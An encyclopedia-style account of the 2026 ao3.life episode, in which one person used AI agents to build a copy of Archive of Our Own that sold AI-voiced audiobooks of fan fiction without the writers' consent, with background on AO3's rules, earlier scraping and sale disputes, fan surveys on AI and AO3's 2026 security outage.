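# The ao3.life episode: an AI-built copy of Archive of Our Own that sold fan fiction as audiobooks

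## Fan fiction, Archive of Our Own and its rules on copying

ao3.life was a website that, for about a day at the start of November 2026, gave away copies of fan writers' stories and sold audiobooks of them in an AI-generated voice, all without the writers' consent. One person built it with AI agents while Archive of Our Own (AO3), the volunteer-run archive where fan writers post their work, was offline after a security incident. AO3 went down on Thursday 29 October and came back on 15 November. The copy site appeared on Sunday 1 November, as Wright reported in *Website Selling 'AI Slop Audiobooks' Shuts Down Following Fierce Backlash From Authors* (2026), and by Monday evening it was gone, according to Cole (2026), in *Vibe Coded AO3 Clone Site Down After Fanfic Authors Buried It*. Its maker, Ganesh, wrote in *An apology from Ganesh* that more than 2,000 takedown requests had come in and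 that the site had sold about 11 audiobooks. By the same account, the stories came from copies already in circulation and not from AO3 itself.

### What fan fiction is

Fan fiction is fiction that fans write with the characters or settings of existing books, films and games, or about real people. A Harry Potter reader might write about what became of two minor characters and post the story online. Many of the stories are romances between two characters. Keaten (2026) reported in *Fans cheer as popular online platform for spinoff stories nears full return* that pairings from Harry Potter, the hockey romance *Heated Rivalry* and anime were the most prominent in the summer of 2026. Fans also make art, videos and audio of this kind, and the word "fanwork" covers all of it, including the fiction.

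Fan fiction is much older than the internet. When Arthur Conan Doyle killed off Sherlock Holmes in 1893, readers wrote and published unauthorised stories about the detective, as Macy recounts in *Fandom's lighthouse in a sea of censorship*. Later fans printed their stories in home-made magazines called fanzines. In 1981 the film company Lucasfilm told the publishers of Star Wars fanzines that they could carry on, provided they printed no pornography.

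Nearly all of this writing is free to read. In return, writers can hope for comments or "kudos", AO3's version of a like. *The AO3 Outage Exposed Fanfiction's Deep Divisions* (Minkel, 2026) reports that in the first days of the shutdown, the fan studies scholar JSA Lowe saw writers hoping that readers would remember how bereft they felt the next time they could leave a comment or kudos. There is also a legal reason to keep money out of fan fiction, discussed below with the rules on selling.

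### AO3 and the organisation behind it

Fans founded the Organization for Transformative Works (OTW), the nonprofit that runs AO3, in 2007. According to the OTW, they had seen too many online services fall under commercial control or disappear, with no concern for the people who had built communities there. AO3's *Terms of Service FAQ* describes a pattern in which companies welcome fanworks while they need users, then later ban some kinds. Macy gives two examples. FanFiction.Net, an older archive, purges adult stories and has banned whole genres, including audio readings. The story platform Wattpad removed LGBT stories from one series after parents complained.

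Fans responded by creating AO3. Macy dates its founding to 2008, and it opened fully to the public in 2009, but it kept its "beta" label until April 2026 (AO3, 2026). Its stated goal is "maximum inclusiveness". In practice, it accepts almost any fanwork that is legal to post in the United States and aims to keep it permanently.

Donations pay for the archive. AO3 carries no paid advertisements and does not sell its users' data, as it promises in its *Terms of Service*. A donation of US$10 makes the donor eligible to join the OTW and vote in its board elections. The OTW (2026) counted 1,040 volunteers on 23 May 2026. Their work is largely clerical. In April 2026 they sorted more than 638,000 of the tags that writers attach to stories, and the committee that enforces the rules received 4,358 tickets. That committee does not screen stories before they are posted, but waits for someone to report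 a problem.

In late October 2026, AO3's front page showed 18,820,000 works, 12 million users and more than 83,250 fandoms. A fandom is the fan base of a particular book, show, band or similar subject, and AO3 files stories by fandom. Keaten reported that fans posted nearly 2.6 million works in 2025 and that AO3's pages drew nearly 40 billion views that year.

### How a story leaves AO3

Anyone can open a story on AO3 without an account unless its author chooses otherwise. Search engines can index the story, and fans can save it to the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. AO3 has no policy against either.

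Every story also has a download button. AO3 (2019) announced a change that lets readers choose among five file formats, including PDF and EPUB, the standard e-book format. Minkel notes that some readers need the files for accessibility, and others prefer an e-reader or paper. In 2015 the OTW considered removing downloads to hinder copying but kept them because some users had little time online or only a phone. The files include each story's tags and statistics as well as its text, so a collection of them already contains much of the information needed for a library catalogue. Neither the author nor AO3 can control a file once it is on a reader's device.

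Scraping means using software to collect web content automatically and in bulk, instead of pressing a button over and over. A program opens a page, saves what it finds, follows the links and repeats. One free tool, ao3downloader, does this for AO3. The user gives it a link, such as one to an author's page or a list of bookmarks, and the program works through all the pages that follow.

AO3 has difficulty stopping companies from collecting AI training data without also stopping readers from backing up their favourite stories, because both may use much the same technique. It limits how fast anyone can fetch pages and watches its traffic for abuse. In December 2022 it also added code to ask Common Crawl, which makes a bulk copy of the web that AI developers train on, not to copy the site. Bots can ignore such requests, though well-behaved ones comply. A stricter option would be to require a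 CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs, for every download. The OTW (2015) rejected this because the puzzles also block people with visual, auditory or cognitive disabilities and people who are not fluent in English. AO3 has therefore tolerated some copying to stay open to readers.

Two newer techniques, AI agents and vibe coding, have made it easier for one person to copy stories and publish the copies. An AI agent is a language model that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using tools such as a browser or a command line. An agent asked to find shared folders of stories can search for links, open them, write code to download the contents and try again when something fails. Vibe coding is building software by telling an AI model what one wants and writing little or no code by hand. Cole used the term for ao3.life.

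#### The archive lock, deletion and drafts

A writer's main defence is the archive lock, a setting that shows a story only to logged-in users. Locking also keeps the story out of search engines, according to AO3's guide for writers. *Restricted Work*, an entry in Fanlore, the fan-history wiki that the OTW also runs, lists other names for a locked story, such as "login-locked".

The lock gives only partial protection. Cole wrote that it keeps AI bots from scraping a work, but AO3 promises only "some protection against large-scale scraping". In 2015 the OTW admitted that a determined copier could open an account for a bot. Any of AO3's 12 million users can also log in, save a locked story and pass it on, and the lock doesn't affect copies made before the author turned it on. One writer quoted by Cole had locked everything on AO3 and still found all of it on ao3.life. Someone could have copied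 the stories while logged in or before they were locked, and the writer had no way to tell which. Writers whose stories were still public on 29 October were worse off because they could not log in to lock them until AO3 came back.

Deletion has the same limit. Authors can remove a story from AO3 at any time, or "orphan" it, which leaves the story up but removes their name from it. AO3 tells its users to respect such a decision and not to repost the work. But AO3 concedes that it cannot remove a story from a dataset that somebody has already made. It also cannot delete a copy saved on a stranger's laptop.

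AO3 is a poor place to keep drafts. AO3 (2015) reminded writers that it deletes an unposted draft one month after its creation. In other release notes, AO3 urged them not to store their only copy there, because the support team cannot restore a deleted work. Careful writers therefore keep unfinished chapters elsewhere. If they use an online document with loose sharing settings, anyone who finds the link can read it, and unfinished drafts later appeared on ao3.life.

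### Asking first, and not selling

Under AO3's *Content Policy*, nobody may upload, translate or record another person's story without permission, even if they credit the author. Some writers post a standing permission on their profile, perhaps on condition that anyone who uses their work names them and links back. Otherwise, people have to ask, and AO3 treats silence as a refusal.

Fan writers do not usually ask the novelist or the studio for permission, but they distinguish between building on a story and copying it. Anyone may write a sequel to another fan's story without asking, as long as it does not copy long passages. Reposting the story itself requires consent, even with the names changed. AO3 bases these rules on its reading of US copyright law, under which the writer of a fanwork owns whatever is original in it.

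A podfic is a fan's recording of a fan fiction story read aloud, by custom free to hear and made with the writer's permission. AO3 treats podfics as copying and classes them with audiobooks, which need the consent of whoever owns the text. It does not host the sound files, but fans can embed them from elsewhere. Fans therefore already had an accepted way to turn a story into audio, which began with asking the author. Under Ganesh's plan, the site instead offered the recordings without asking first, charged for anything past the opening three minutes, and left it to writers to get in touch.

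Charging for the stories broke a stricter rule. AO3 forbids tip jars, paywalls and paid commissions anywhere on the site, and AO3 (2025) counts even "Thanks for the coffee!" as a violation. It also forbids anyone to charge for access to its stories, whether through a paid app or by copying them for sale. AO3 acknowledges that many people now choose to earn from their creative work and that commercial promotion often appears on the site despite the ban, though linking to a tip jar for one's own writing is different from selling someone else's story.

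In April 2015, fans found that an earlier site, Ebooks Tree, was charging for access to files of AO3 stories. The OTW investigated and concluded that the site was linking to download files on AO3's servers rather than hosting its own copies, so AO3 blocked downloads through those links. The OTW also warned that the site might be a scheme to collect credit card numbers. Fans asked whether the OTW could file one claim for everybody, but it could not, because writers who post on AO3 keep ownership of their work and give the site permission to display it. Instead, the OTW supplied a template for takedown requests, and each writer had to send their own. The same arrangement held in 2026, which is one reason Ganesh received thousands of separate messages.

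Many fans also believe that selling one fan story puts other fan fiction at risk. Their writing depends on characters that belong to somebody else, and the OTW's position is that "noncommercial, transformative fanworks" are fair use, meaning a use that US copyright law allows without the owner's permission. If that argument depends partly on the work being noncommercial, anyone who sells fan fiction weakens it for everyone. A visible seller might also give a studio that has tolerated fan fiction a reason to stop, and its lawyers might not distinguish between the seller and the writers. Lucasfilm's 1981 letters show that such tolerance can come with conditions. The OTW exists partly to fight these cases, but it tells users that it cannot guarantee to fight every one.

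The OTW's own lawyers are more measured about the danger. They point out that whether money changes hands is one of several factors a court weighs, and that a free work can infringe copyright while a commercial one might not.

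## Earlier attempts to narrate, sell or collect fan fiction, 2023 to 2025

Ebooks Tree had charged for access to files of individual stories. The next dispute over money was about software companies that had trained language models on fan fiction, along with much of the public web, and sold access to those models.

### 2023: fan fiction in the training data

Fans found out through the omegaverse, a shared fan fiction setting in which people are alphas, betas or omegas and pair off accordingly. The setting began among fans of the television series *Supernatural* in 2010. Black and Jacobs (2025) recount in *Fans and AI* how Sudowrite, a paid writing tool that ran on several language models, surprised its creator and users by producing text with specific omegaverse details. Rose Eveleth reported the finding in Wired on 15 May 2023.

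The details suggested that the training data included fan fiction, but they couldn't show which site it came from, since AO3 is not the only open archive. *AI and Data Scraping on the Archive*, a statement the Organization for Transformative Works (OTW) published the same month, confirmed that Common Crawl's bulk copy of the web had included AO3 data and that developers had used that copy to train models such as ChatGPT. One fan writer told Gizmodo readers that anyone who had played with ChatGPT had used the writer's work. Nobody outside OpenAI could check whether a particular story had been used for training, but it was a fair guess if the story was public.

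AO3's request to Common Crawl in December 2022 came too late for the pages already collected. The OTW also said that its limits on bulk copying applied to researchers and dataset builders too, and that its legal committee had told the US Copyright Office that writers should be able to opt out of AI training sets. Many fans thought writers shouldn't have to do the work of opting out. One commenter under the statement wanted the OTW to ask for an opt-in instead, because some writers would never learn of the training and others had died.

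AO3's decision to accept AI-generated stories caused more anger. The row began with an interview in which Betsy Rosenblatt, who chaired the OTW's legal committee, sounded enthusiastic about AI. Some commenters wanted her to resign. The OTW reasoned that its mission to preserve fanworks covered AI-generated stories too, although posting many of them in a short time might break its spam rules. Critics replied that a computer cannot be a fan and that its stories came from stolen ones. Defenders answered that no detector was reliable enough to enforce a ban, so people would just stop labelling their AI-generated work. Futurism's *Is the internet ready for AI-generated fan fiction?* reported that writers were threatening to pull their work from AO3. AO3 kept the policy, and a number of writers locked their work.

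### 2024: bound copies for sale

In 2024 outsiders started picking out particular stories to sell, whereas a model trained on millions of stories doesn't offer any one of them for sale. In *The Endless Appetite for Fanfiction*, Minkel (2024) thought this felt different to writers from the loss of "some undifferentiated mass of millions of texts".

Booksellers were the first to do so that year. Some fans print and bind stories they love as a hobby, and many of them take pride in not charging for it. Sellers on Etsy, an online marketplace known for handmade goods, offered bound copies for profit, at up to $100 a book, according to Cole. Many claimed to bind the books by hand but actually ordered cheap print-on-demand copies and raised the price.

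One of the Etsy sellers' most popular titles was *Manacled*, a story about Draco Malfoy and Hermione Granger from Harry Potter that was then the second-most-read work on AO3. Attempts to stop the sellers failed because new ones kept appearing. Early in 2024 SenLinYu, who wrote *Manacled*, announced that it would come off the archive and that a commercial version would follow in 2025. By late February other writers of the same pairing had deleted their work from the internet, and hobby binders who had never charged anyone were being blamed for what the sellers did.

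### lore.fm and Word Stream

lore.fm was an app that read fan fiction aloud in a synthetic voice. Its makers called it "Audible for AO3", after Amazon's audiobook service. A user pasted in the link to a story and within a few minutes received an audio stream. There was also a weekly recap of what the user had listened to. Fanlore's *Lore.fm* dates the first announcement, on TikTok, to 7 May 2024 and an explanatory video to 9 May. The app came out on 16 May, for people with an invitation code, and on 17 May its makers said they were withdrawing it because of the backlash.

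Some fans welcomed an easier way to listen to stories, while others objected that writers would have to opt out if they did not want the app to read their work. Fans grew more distrustful when they looked into who was behind the app. Its makers had presented lore.fm as a small accessibility project, but according to Minkel it was backed by a team of tech entrepreneurs who were trying to generate stories with AI.

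Word Stream came to light seven months later. According to atitagain's *Hundred of Fics Stolen by A.I. Scraper for Profit*, the fan writer Easter Kingston noticed on 22 December 2024 that one of her stories, a *Supergirl* romance, was getting more visitors than usual. She never found out why, but while looking she discovered the story on Word Stream, a subscription website and app marketed as the "Netflix of audiobooks". Cliff Weitzman, chief executive of the text-to-speech company Speechify, ran it.

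Word Stream had copied finished, popular stories from AO3 and used AI to produce the narration, summaries and covers. One writer guessed that it had a cut-off of 50,000 views, because it had taken one of the writer's stories with just over 70,000 views but not another with about 47,000, which had more kudos and bookmarks. Many fans could tell from the covers that Word Stream had used AI. Black and Jacobs note that the covers mostly showed what looked like heterosexual couples, though many of the stories were about queer ones.

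The number of stories is uncertain. Fanlore's *Theft of Fanfiction Perpetrated by Cliff Weitzman, WordStream, Speechify* follows Kingston in putting it in the thousands, while Black and Jacobs, like atitagain, write of hundreds. The total is hard to establish now because fans could no longer browse the collection after Weitzman hid it. The Fanlore entry is partisan, as its title shows, and draws heavily on Kingston's own posts, but it is the fullest record of what Weitzman told people.

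According to that record, Weitzman answered the first complaints by citing his dyslexia and a plan to let listeners tip the writers. He offered to remove the work of anyone who emailed him a valid claim. One writer who did so had already recorded her own stories and told him that audio versions existed. He replied that this was "extremely rare", although AO3 has enough podfics that it lets readers filter for them. The site then went offline for several hours and returned without its fan fiction category. Kingston could not tell whether Weitzman, complaints to the host or a surge of visitors had taken it down. According to the headline of atitagain's article, Weitzman admitted stealing hundreds of stories, but Fanlore found no public admission of wrongdoing.

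Subscribers who had opened a story before the change could still reach it through the app, according to Fanlore, and Google still listed the pages. Weitzman told at least one writer privately that the stories would disappear by the end of December.

Writers who wanted to complain to the companies serving Weitzman's site first had to find out which ones to contact. Some wrote to GoDaddy, where he had registered the site's name, and got contradictory answers. Another filed a complaint with Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, and learned that a third company, DigitalOcean, hosted the files. The OTW seems to have stayed out of the dispute. One fan called its silence "kinda understandable" but suggested alerting well-known writers whose work Weitzman had taken.

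#### How the two services compare

Both services offered fan fiction in an AI voice and defended this as help for people who find reading hard. Fans could reply to both that podfics already existed and that phones can read text aloud, but this reply is stronger against Word Stream. A lore.fm listener had already found a story on AO3, so the app did roughly what the phone does, perhaps in a better voice. Word Stream was in practice acting as a publisher, because it copied stories before any listener had asked for them, packaged them and put them behind a subscription.

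The difference also affected whether writers could find out that their work was being used. A lore.fm user could have pasted in a link without the writer knowing, so an opt-out was weak protection. Word Stream's catalogue was visible to search engines, and writers could look up a title and find it there. This helped to bring Word Stream down, because other writers could check what Kingston's first post said for themselves.

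Neither lore.fm nor Word Stream asked writers first, and both backed down under public pressure before any court was involved. lore.fm had advertised for nine days before it opened, so its critics were ready, and it shut after a day. Because it made audio on request, it had little left to offer once it closed. Word Stream's fan fiction section disappeared within hours of the outcry, but the company still had its library. ao3.life later followed Word Stream's model, copying stories in advance and promising money to writers who came forward.

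### 2025: 12.6 million stories on Hugging Face

In early April 2025, a user called nyuuzyou uploaded about 12.6 million AO3 stories to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and training datasets, The Verge's *Fanfiction writers battle AI, one scrape at a time* reported. This is the largest known copy of AO3.

AO3 gives every work an ID number, and nyuuzyou went through the numbers from 1 to 63,200,000 and kept every work that was open to the public. About one number in five led to a story. The others presumably belonged to works that their authors had locked, deleted or never posted. AO3 held nearly 15 million works at the time, so the dataset contained more than four-fifths of the archive. According to nyuuzyou's *Dataset Card for Archive of Our Own (AO3)*, each entry had the full text, title, author's username, fandom, tags and word count.

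The dataset was the work of a user called nyuuzyou, not a company. In the announcement, *Archive of Our Own (AO3) Dataset*, nyuuzyou called it "the most expensive dataset I've created so far" and thanked 100 followers. A Hugging Face post shows that the same user had also posted more than 815,740 stories from Fimfiction.net, a fan fiction site. Fanlore's *Theft of Fanworks Perpetrated by nyuuzyou* lists six other platforms, most of them for art, whose users had work taken in the same campaign.

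PaperDemon, one of the six, raised the alarm on 15 April. Hundreds of AO3 users posted furious replies on Reddit, and a Tumblr account called ao3scrapesearch built a search engine where writers could look up their usernames. Artfol, an art platform on the list, gave its users a template letter to send to Hugging Face. Many AO3 writers locked their stories, but this scrape had already happened.

This time the OTW sent Hugging Face a takedown notice, and Hugging Face disabled access to the dataset. By 23 April all of nyuuzyou's datasets from the seven platforms were down, at least temporarily. nyuuzyou filed a counter-notice, a formal objection that can lead a host to restore what it has removed, and a week later was still waiting for an answer. By then nyuuzyou had also uploaded the data to ModelScope, a Chinese platform, and to a personal website hosted in Russia. The ModelScope copy disappeared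 within hours, but the Russian one stayed up. Fans did not expect a Russian host to honour an American notice, and some proposed instead telling the Russian and Chinese governments that the files were full of LGBTQ stories and pornography.

A few Hugging Face users took nyuuzyou's side. One of them, hikitoxin, argued that the OTW had no right to send the notice because it did not own the stories, and that the dataset was fair use anyway. The ownership argument was awkward for the OTW, which had said much the same in the Ebooks Tree case. But hikitoxin conceded that each writer could send a notice, so that argument did not affect the writers' own rights. Another user, Kalomaze, thought people were angry at the wrong target, because large AI companies had trained on the same kind of material without disclosing it, and a takedown hurt only hobbyists and others who worked in the open. Kalomaze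 may be right about who gets caught, but that is no reason why writers should have to accept either group using their work.

#### Why the copies survive

A takedown notice can make a host stop distributing a file, but it does not remove the copies people have already downloaded. After Hugging Face closed the AO3 dataset, its page still showed 2,244 downloads in the previous month. That figure is not a count of people, since one user may download many times or fetch only part of the collection, but one complete copy is enough for someone to upload it again. The writer then has to find each new upload and send a notice to its new host, which may be in a country where the notice has no legal force.

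A removed dataset can also be rebuilt from metadata. trentmkelly's *Archive of Our Own (AO3) Fanfiction Metadata Archive Dataset* offered titles, tags and ID numbers for about 13 million AO3 works. It left out the stories but included directions for fetching them. Another user duplicated it, and a duplicate was still on Hugging Face in 2026. The metadata covers more works than nyuuzyou's dataset, which suggests that it may have come from a separate scrape. If so, removing every copy of nyuuzyou's files would not have affected it.

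A story that was public in early 2025 is probably in nyuuzyou's dataset even if its author has since locked or deleted it. Ganesh later loaded an old dataset of AO3 stories into ao3.life.

*FicSim* (2025), a dataset for testing how well software judges the similarity of long stories, was built with the writers' permission. The researchers wrote to each author through AO3, explained how they would use the work and asked for a signed consent form. Authors could withdraw at any time. The approach is slow, and nobody could use it to collect 12.6 million stories, but it shows that AO3's writers can be reached, contrary to what people who copy stories without asking first sometimes imply.

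### What fan writers and readers think of AI

Anger on Reddit and Tumblr comes from people who care enough to post. In *Fanfiction in the Age of AI*, Alfassi, Cooper and colleagues (2025) tried to find out what fans think more generally, using an anonymous online survey shared through mailing lists, Discord servers and social media from May to July 2024. They discarded 332 of the 489 responses as suspected bots, many of which had answered only the compulsory questions, spending five or six seconds on each. That left 157 people, of whom 90 wrote fan fiction and 67 only read it.

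Asked about the growing use of AI in fan fiction writing, 43% were opposed and two people were excited. Most of the rest were cautious but open-minded, or said it depended on how people used it. Larger majorities agreed on specific worries:

| View | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Authors should be open about their use of AI | 86% |
| AI stories might flood fan fiction sites and overshadow human ones | 83% |
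| AI-written fan fiction endangers the social side of the community | 76% |
| Knowing that AI had generated a story would lower their interest in it | 66% |
| Worries about AI in fan fiction might be exaggerated | 31% |

About 62% of the writers in the sample opposed more AI, compared with about 16% of those who only read. Writers made up 56 of the 67 opponents. The groups are small, but the gap is too wide to put down to a few unusual answers. It also suggests that a service like lore.fm could find willing listeners among fans whose favourite writers wanted it gone.

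Many writers had used AI tools despite this opposition, including 39% who had used ChatGPT and 47% who had used Grammarly, a writing checker that the researchers counted as AI. Of the 90 writers, 67 reported using at least one of the listed tools and 30 reported never using any, so the totals don't quite add up. Alfassi and colleagues found that respondents distinguished fairly consistently between AI that helps a writer and AI that replaces one. About 83% of respondents would read a story whose author had used AI only to check spelling and grammar, while writers largely rejected AI first drafts. Writers with more than ten years in fandom were the most resistant to AI, and newcomers were the most relaxed about it.

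The survey is a limited guide to the mood of November 2026. It began in the month when lore.fm appeared and shut down, and it closed before Word Stream and the Hugging Face dataset appeared. Most of its questions were about people writing with AI. Consent to training came up mainly in the open answers, where one reader called such training "theft from actual writers". The main questions did not cover AI narration of somebody else's story.

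A newer and much larger survey, *Our Survey on Creativity, Writing, and Reading in the Age of AI* (Mizrach, 2026), has a weaker sample. Its 5,202 respondents answered a call on social media in April 2026, and many came from fan writing communities. Mizrach's company, Ellipsus, sells a writing tool on the promise that it contains no AI, so its followers were likely to dislike AI already. The survey is better evidence of what had changed than of how common each view was. Nearly half of the respondents worried that readers would mistake their work for AI. Some had simplified their vocabulary, cut dashes or added deliberate mistakes to look human, and others had stopped posting because they did not want to supply training data. One fan fiction writer said that their stories had never been meant to earn money, but an AI company was now earning money from them without any right to.

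Few people on AO3 admit to using AI. In May 2025 Ellipsus published a count of just over 5,000 works with tags for generative AI, or about one in 3,000, and thought the real number was probably much higher. Writers who add the tag can expect some readers to block them, so suspicion has fallen on writers who don't add it. In June 2026 a group of fans began a campaign to expose authors who used AI, and The Verge's *The fanfiction community is at war with AI — and itself* warned that their detection methods were so questionable that they could implicate any fan writer.

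## The shutdown of 29 October 2026 and the copies readers shared

AO3 went offline early on Thursday 29 October 2026, which some readers still thought of as Wednesday night. One of them was clicking through to the next chapter of a story when a maintenance notice appeared. She told Cole for *‘Wake Up Call’* (2026) that she took it as "a sign from the universe to go to bed". Other visitors got a "Bad Gateway" error, according to Keaten. AO3 had gone down often enough in recent years that fans mostly responded to such notices by joking about how they would survive until the next day.

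### The first day

The OTW reports faults on a public status page. In a little over 18 hours, the Organization for Transformative Works (2026) posted four messages there:

| Time (UTC) | Time in New York | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October, 07:13 | Thursday, 3:13 am | AO3 is down for maintenance |
| 29 October, 09:03 | Thursday, 5:03 am | The work will take at least 12 hours, perhaps longer |
| 29 October, 17:41 | Thursday, 1:41 pm | AO3 should return in about two weeks, but it could take four |
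| 30 October, 01:27 | Thursday, 9:27 pm | The OTW has found evidence of a security incident; AO3 will stay down for at least two weeks |

The estimated length of the shutdown grew from hours to weeks before the OTW gave a reason. For nearly eight hours, readers knew that AO3 might be gone for a month, with maintenance as the only explanation. *Massive Fanfic Site Archive of Our Own Says It’s Going Down* (Cole, 2026) reported the new estimate that afternoon under the line "Oh my god?". That evening, an OTW spokesperson told Cole that the organisation did not expect to lose any data and had nothing else to add yet.

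It is unclear when the OTW realised it had a security problem. In its message at 01:27, the OTW said only that it had detected the evidence "earlier today". The volunteers may have taken the site down because they already suspected something, or they may have found the problem during ordinary maintenance. They had probably found it by 17:41, since routine work rarely grows from 12 hours to four weeks.

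The shutdown came at a bad time for writers. Many were in the last days of Kinktober, an annual challenge to post a story or chapter every day in October in response to a sexual prompt. The reader who had gone to bed was also a writer, and she had been rushing to finish a story for Halloween. Many people also try to write a whole novel in November.

### What the OTW has disclosed

The message of 30 October is still the fullest account of the incident. The OTW next updated the status page on 6 November, writing that repairs were going well and that its original estimate still held. It brought AO3 back on 15 November at 08:00 UTC, 17 days and 47 minutes after the first notice, although some features stayed off. The latest entry, from 4 December, concerns those features and adds nothing about what happened.

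#### Stories and drafts

The OTW said from the start that nobody had deleted any AO3 data and that works, bookmarks and kudos were safe. But AO3 deletes drafts after one month, so a writer who had started one on 1 October could expect to lose it during the shutdown, with no way to log in and save it. On 6 November the OTW said it was working to prevent this. When the site returned, the OTW confirmed that it had paused the deletions in time and that no drafts had been lost. It kept the pause in place until 29 November so that people could save their work.

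#### Account details

The OTW was less certain about the user database, which holds usernames, email addresses, IP addresses (which identify a user's internet connection) and hashed (scrambled) passwords. A site can check a login against a hash but can't easily turn the hash back into the password. Someone who steals the hashes can still guess common passwords, hash each guess the same way and look for a match, so on 30 October the OTW told people to change their password on any other site where they had used the same one. On 15 November, once they could log in again, it suggested they consider changing their AO3 password too.

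On 30 October the OTW did not believe that anyone had stolen the database but could not rule it out. On 15 November, after more than two weeks of work with help from an outside security firm, it had "no reason to believe" that anyone had compromised the database but still could not rule it out. The OTW has not said why. The review may have been unfinished, or the records may have been too incomplete to prove that nothing had left the servers.

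Many fan writers would worry more about being identified than about a stolen password. They publish under pen names, often write explicit stories and may not want their family or employer to know. The OTW pointed out that AO3 does not collect real names and keeps donors' details in a separate system. But many email addresses contain their owner's name, and a stolen copy of the database would link those addresses to pen names.

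#### The cause

The OTW has not said how the incident happened or who was responsible. On 15 November it declined to describe the changes it was making to the site, "as this is a security incident", and it had given no cause by 4 December. *What Happened to AO3?* (Prada, 2026) puts "intrusion" in quotation marks, but the word does not appear in the OTW's status log.

An OTW representative told CNET that the shutdown had no connection to PHP2Shell, a set of serious flaws in PHP, the programming language that much of the web runs on. AO3 runs on Ruby on Rails, a different web technology. Several sites had gone offline earlier in October to fix the flaws, and some people assumed that AO3 was affected too. In mid-November, Carpenter (2026) repeated the denial in *AO3 Returns After 'Security Incident' Took The Fan Fiction Website Offline*.

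The features still off in December were user icons, the import of stories from other websites, and downloads in any format except HTML, the format of ordinary web pages. These require AO3's servers to process images, fetch outside pages and build files, respectively. The OTW may have been particularly worried about that kind of work, but this is a guess, and it may simply have found those features the hardest to check.

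Keaten also suggested that AI-enabled exploits might have played a part. Mel Stanfill, a University of Central Florida professor who has written about volunteer-run content moderation, told Keaten that such incidents would probably continue because AI-enabled coding makes it faster to find and exploit flaws. The quoted comment is a forecast about websites in general, not a finding about AO3. Stanfill thought AO3's return was "relatively quick" and noted that even companies with billions in revenue struggle with these problems. Stanfill volunteers for an OTW academic journal but does not speak for the organisation.

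### Earlier outages and the Fanlore breach

The longest earlier outage is believed to be the one in July 2023, when a distributed denial-of-service attack sent AO3 so many requests from so many computers that ordinary visitors couldn't get through. AO3 (2023) dated the trouble from about noon UTC on 10 July to 4 pm on 11 July, or 28 hours. Cloudflare's *Organization for Transformative Works* gives the same figure, while Minkel puts it at 30 hours. The 2026 shutdown lasted roughly 14 times as long.

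The attack started small, and the OTW's volunteers tried several ways of blocking it, but these brought the site up only intermittently. They effectively ended the attack by turning on a service from Cloudflare, a company that filters web traffic, to check visitors before letting them in. Some people had to solve a CAPTCHA, and some older devices couldn't reach AO3 at all. The OTW had rejected CAPTCHAs for downloads in 2015 but accepted them during the attack as a temporary measure.

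Gizmodo reported that a group calling itself Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility and demanded $30,000 in Bitcoin. The OTW told users not to believe the claim. Meanwhile, a scammer impersonated AO3's status account on Twitter to collect money from fans.

A flood of traffic makes a site unreachable without anyone breaking in, and AO3 could say within days that no data had been compromised. The volunteers only had to filter the traffic. After a suspected break-in, they would have to find out what any intruder had accessed or changed and fix the vulnerability before it was safe to let users back, which helps explain why the 2026 repairs took weeks.

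AO3 also had a long outage in March 2026, but nobody had attacked it. The site slowed down on Sunday 1 March, came back briefly and crashed again. By late Monday evening the OTW had traced the trouble to an upgrade a few days before, according to the Daily Dot. The OTW believed the new version of its database software had a bug.

The OTW had dealt with an actual break-in two months before the shutdown, when it found in August 2026 that someone had gained access to its wiki, Fanlore. Have I Been Pwned's *Fanlore Data Breach* reports that the exposed data included 145,000 email addresses, along with usernames and hashed passwords. The OTW gave the data to Have I Been Pwned, a service that lets people check whether their details have leaked. Fanlore had hashed some passwords with MD5, an old method that computers can run so fast that a thief can test enormous numbers of guesses. It had hashed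 the others with PBKDF2, which is stronger because it is deliberately slow.

Nobody has shown a link between the Fanlore breach and the AO3 incident. A thief could have tried the Fanlore passwords on AO3, and some would presumably have worked, because people reuse passwords. But an ordinary login opens only one person's account, which would not explain why the OTW had to close the whole site. An account with special access could explain it, but there is no evidence that a thief got into one.

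### Where readers and writers went

When AO3 went down in 2023, readers passed around old screenshots and hand-coded fan pages, or grudgingly tried other archives, and the site was back before anyone needed much more. This time the shutdown was expected to last two to four weeks, and Minkel saw people who seemed panicked at the thought of a month without the site. The long estimate also gave readers a reason to build something that would last, and shared collections of stories started appearing within hours.

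Fans also wrote tutorials for one another. A Google Docs guide titled *WHAT TO DO WHILE AO3 IS DOWN* sent readers to FicHub, the Wayback Machine and a compilation of Google Drive folders.

FicHub is a website that converts a link to an online story into a downloadable file. According to the guide, it still worked for AO3 stories if the reader had the link. AO3 was unreachable, so FicHub must have been supplying copies it had saved earlier. Finding the link was the harder part because AO3's search was down, and the guide suggested looking through old posts in which fans had recommended stories.

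The Wayback Machine let people open saved copies of AO3's pages and click through to a story more or less as usual. It had only the pages that someone had already saved, and Burlingame (2026), in *AO3 Will Be Down For Weeks*, noted that AO3 changes too often for an outside archive to keep a meaningful copy. If the last snapshot of a story was from June, the chapters from July onwards were missing. Locked stories were missing too, because the Wayback Machine can save only what a visitor without an account can see. Prada, citing The New York Times, wrote that so many readers tried it anyway that the Internet Archive, the nonprofit that runs it, came under strain.

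Other archives noticed the sudden demand. Sufficient Velocity, a forum that hosts fan fiction, welcomed AO3's users with a banner and mentioned a "big influx" of guests. Wattpad posted on X that it was there to support people "during this difficult time", and most people who replied told it to go away. FanFiction.net was an option for some, though it is more basic than AO3.

#### Writers in the middle of a story

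Writers couldn't easily continue their unfinished stories on another website. One writer, Ren, told Cole about two long works in progress, including a 130,000-word *Pokémon* story. Ren could have posted the next chapter on Tumblr, but new readers there would have had no way to read the rest. Ren expected to leave both stories on hold. Another author, Selkie Myth, had a story due to finish during the shutdown and moved it to the forum Space Battles, planning to copy the chapters back to AO3 later.

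Ren had also seen authors share new chapters through links to Google Docs or to the writing tool Ellipsus. Google links to fan fiction were now coming both from writers sharing their own work and from readers sharing saved copies of other people's stories. Anyone collecting these links in bulk would have had trouble telling the two kinds apart.

### The shared folders

In the first hours of the shutdown, readers began to fill shared Google Drive folders with stories they had downloaded from AO3. These folders mattered most for what came next. Readers traded PDFs and EPUBs, and some put stories into Google Docs. Others made lists of the folders, so one link led to many collections. Minkel describes the drives as massive and communally sourced.

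Each folder held whatever its contributors had kept, usually stories they loved or were afraid of losing, and nobody had planned the collections as a copy of AO3. A writer who spoke to Cole on the second day recommended downloading favourites in case a website crashes, hackers break in or "an author decides to suddenly delete their fic". She was thinking of going back to FanFiction.net to save and print some of her old favourites.

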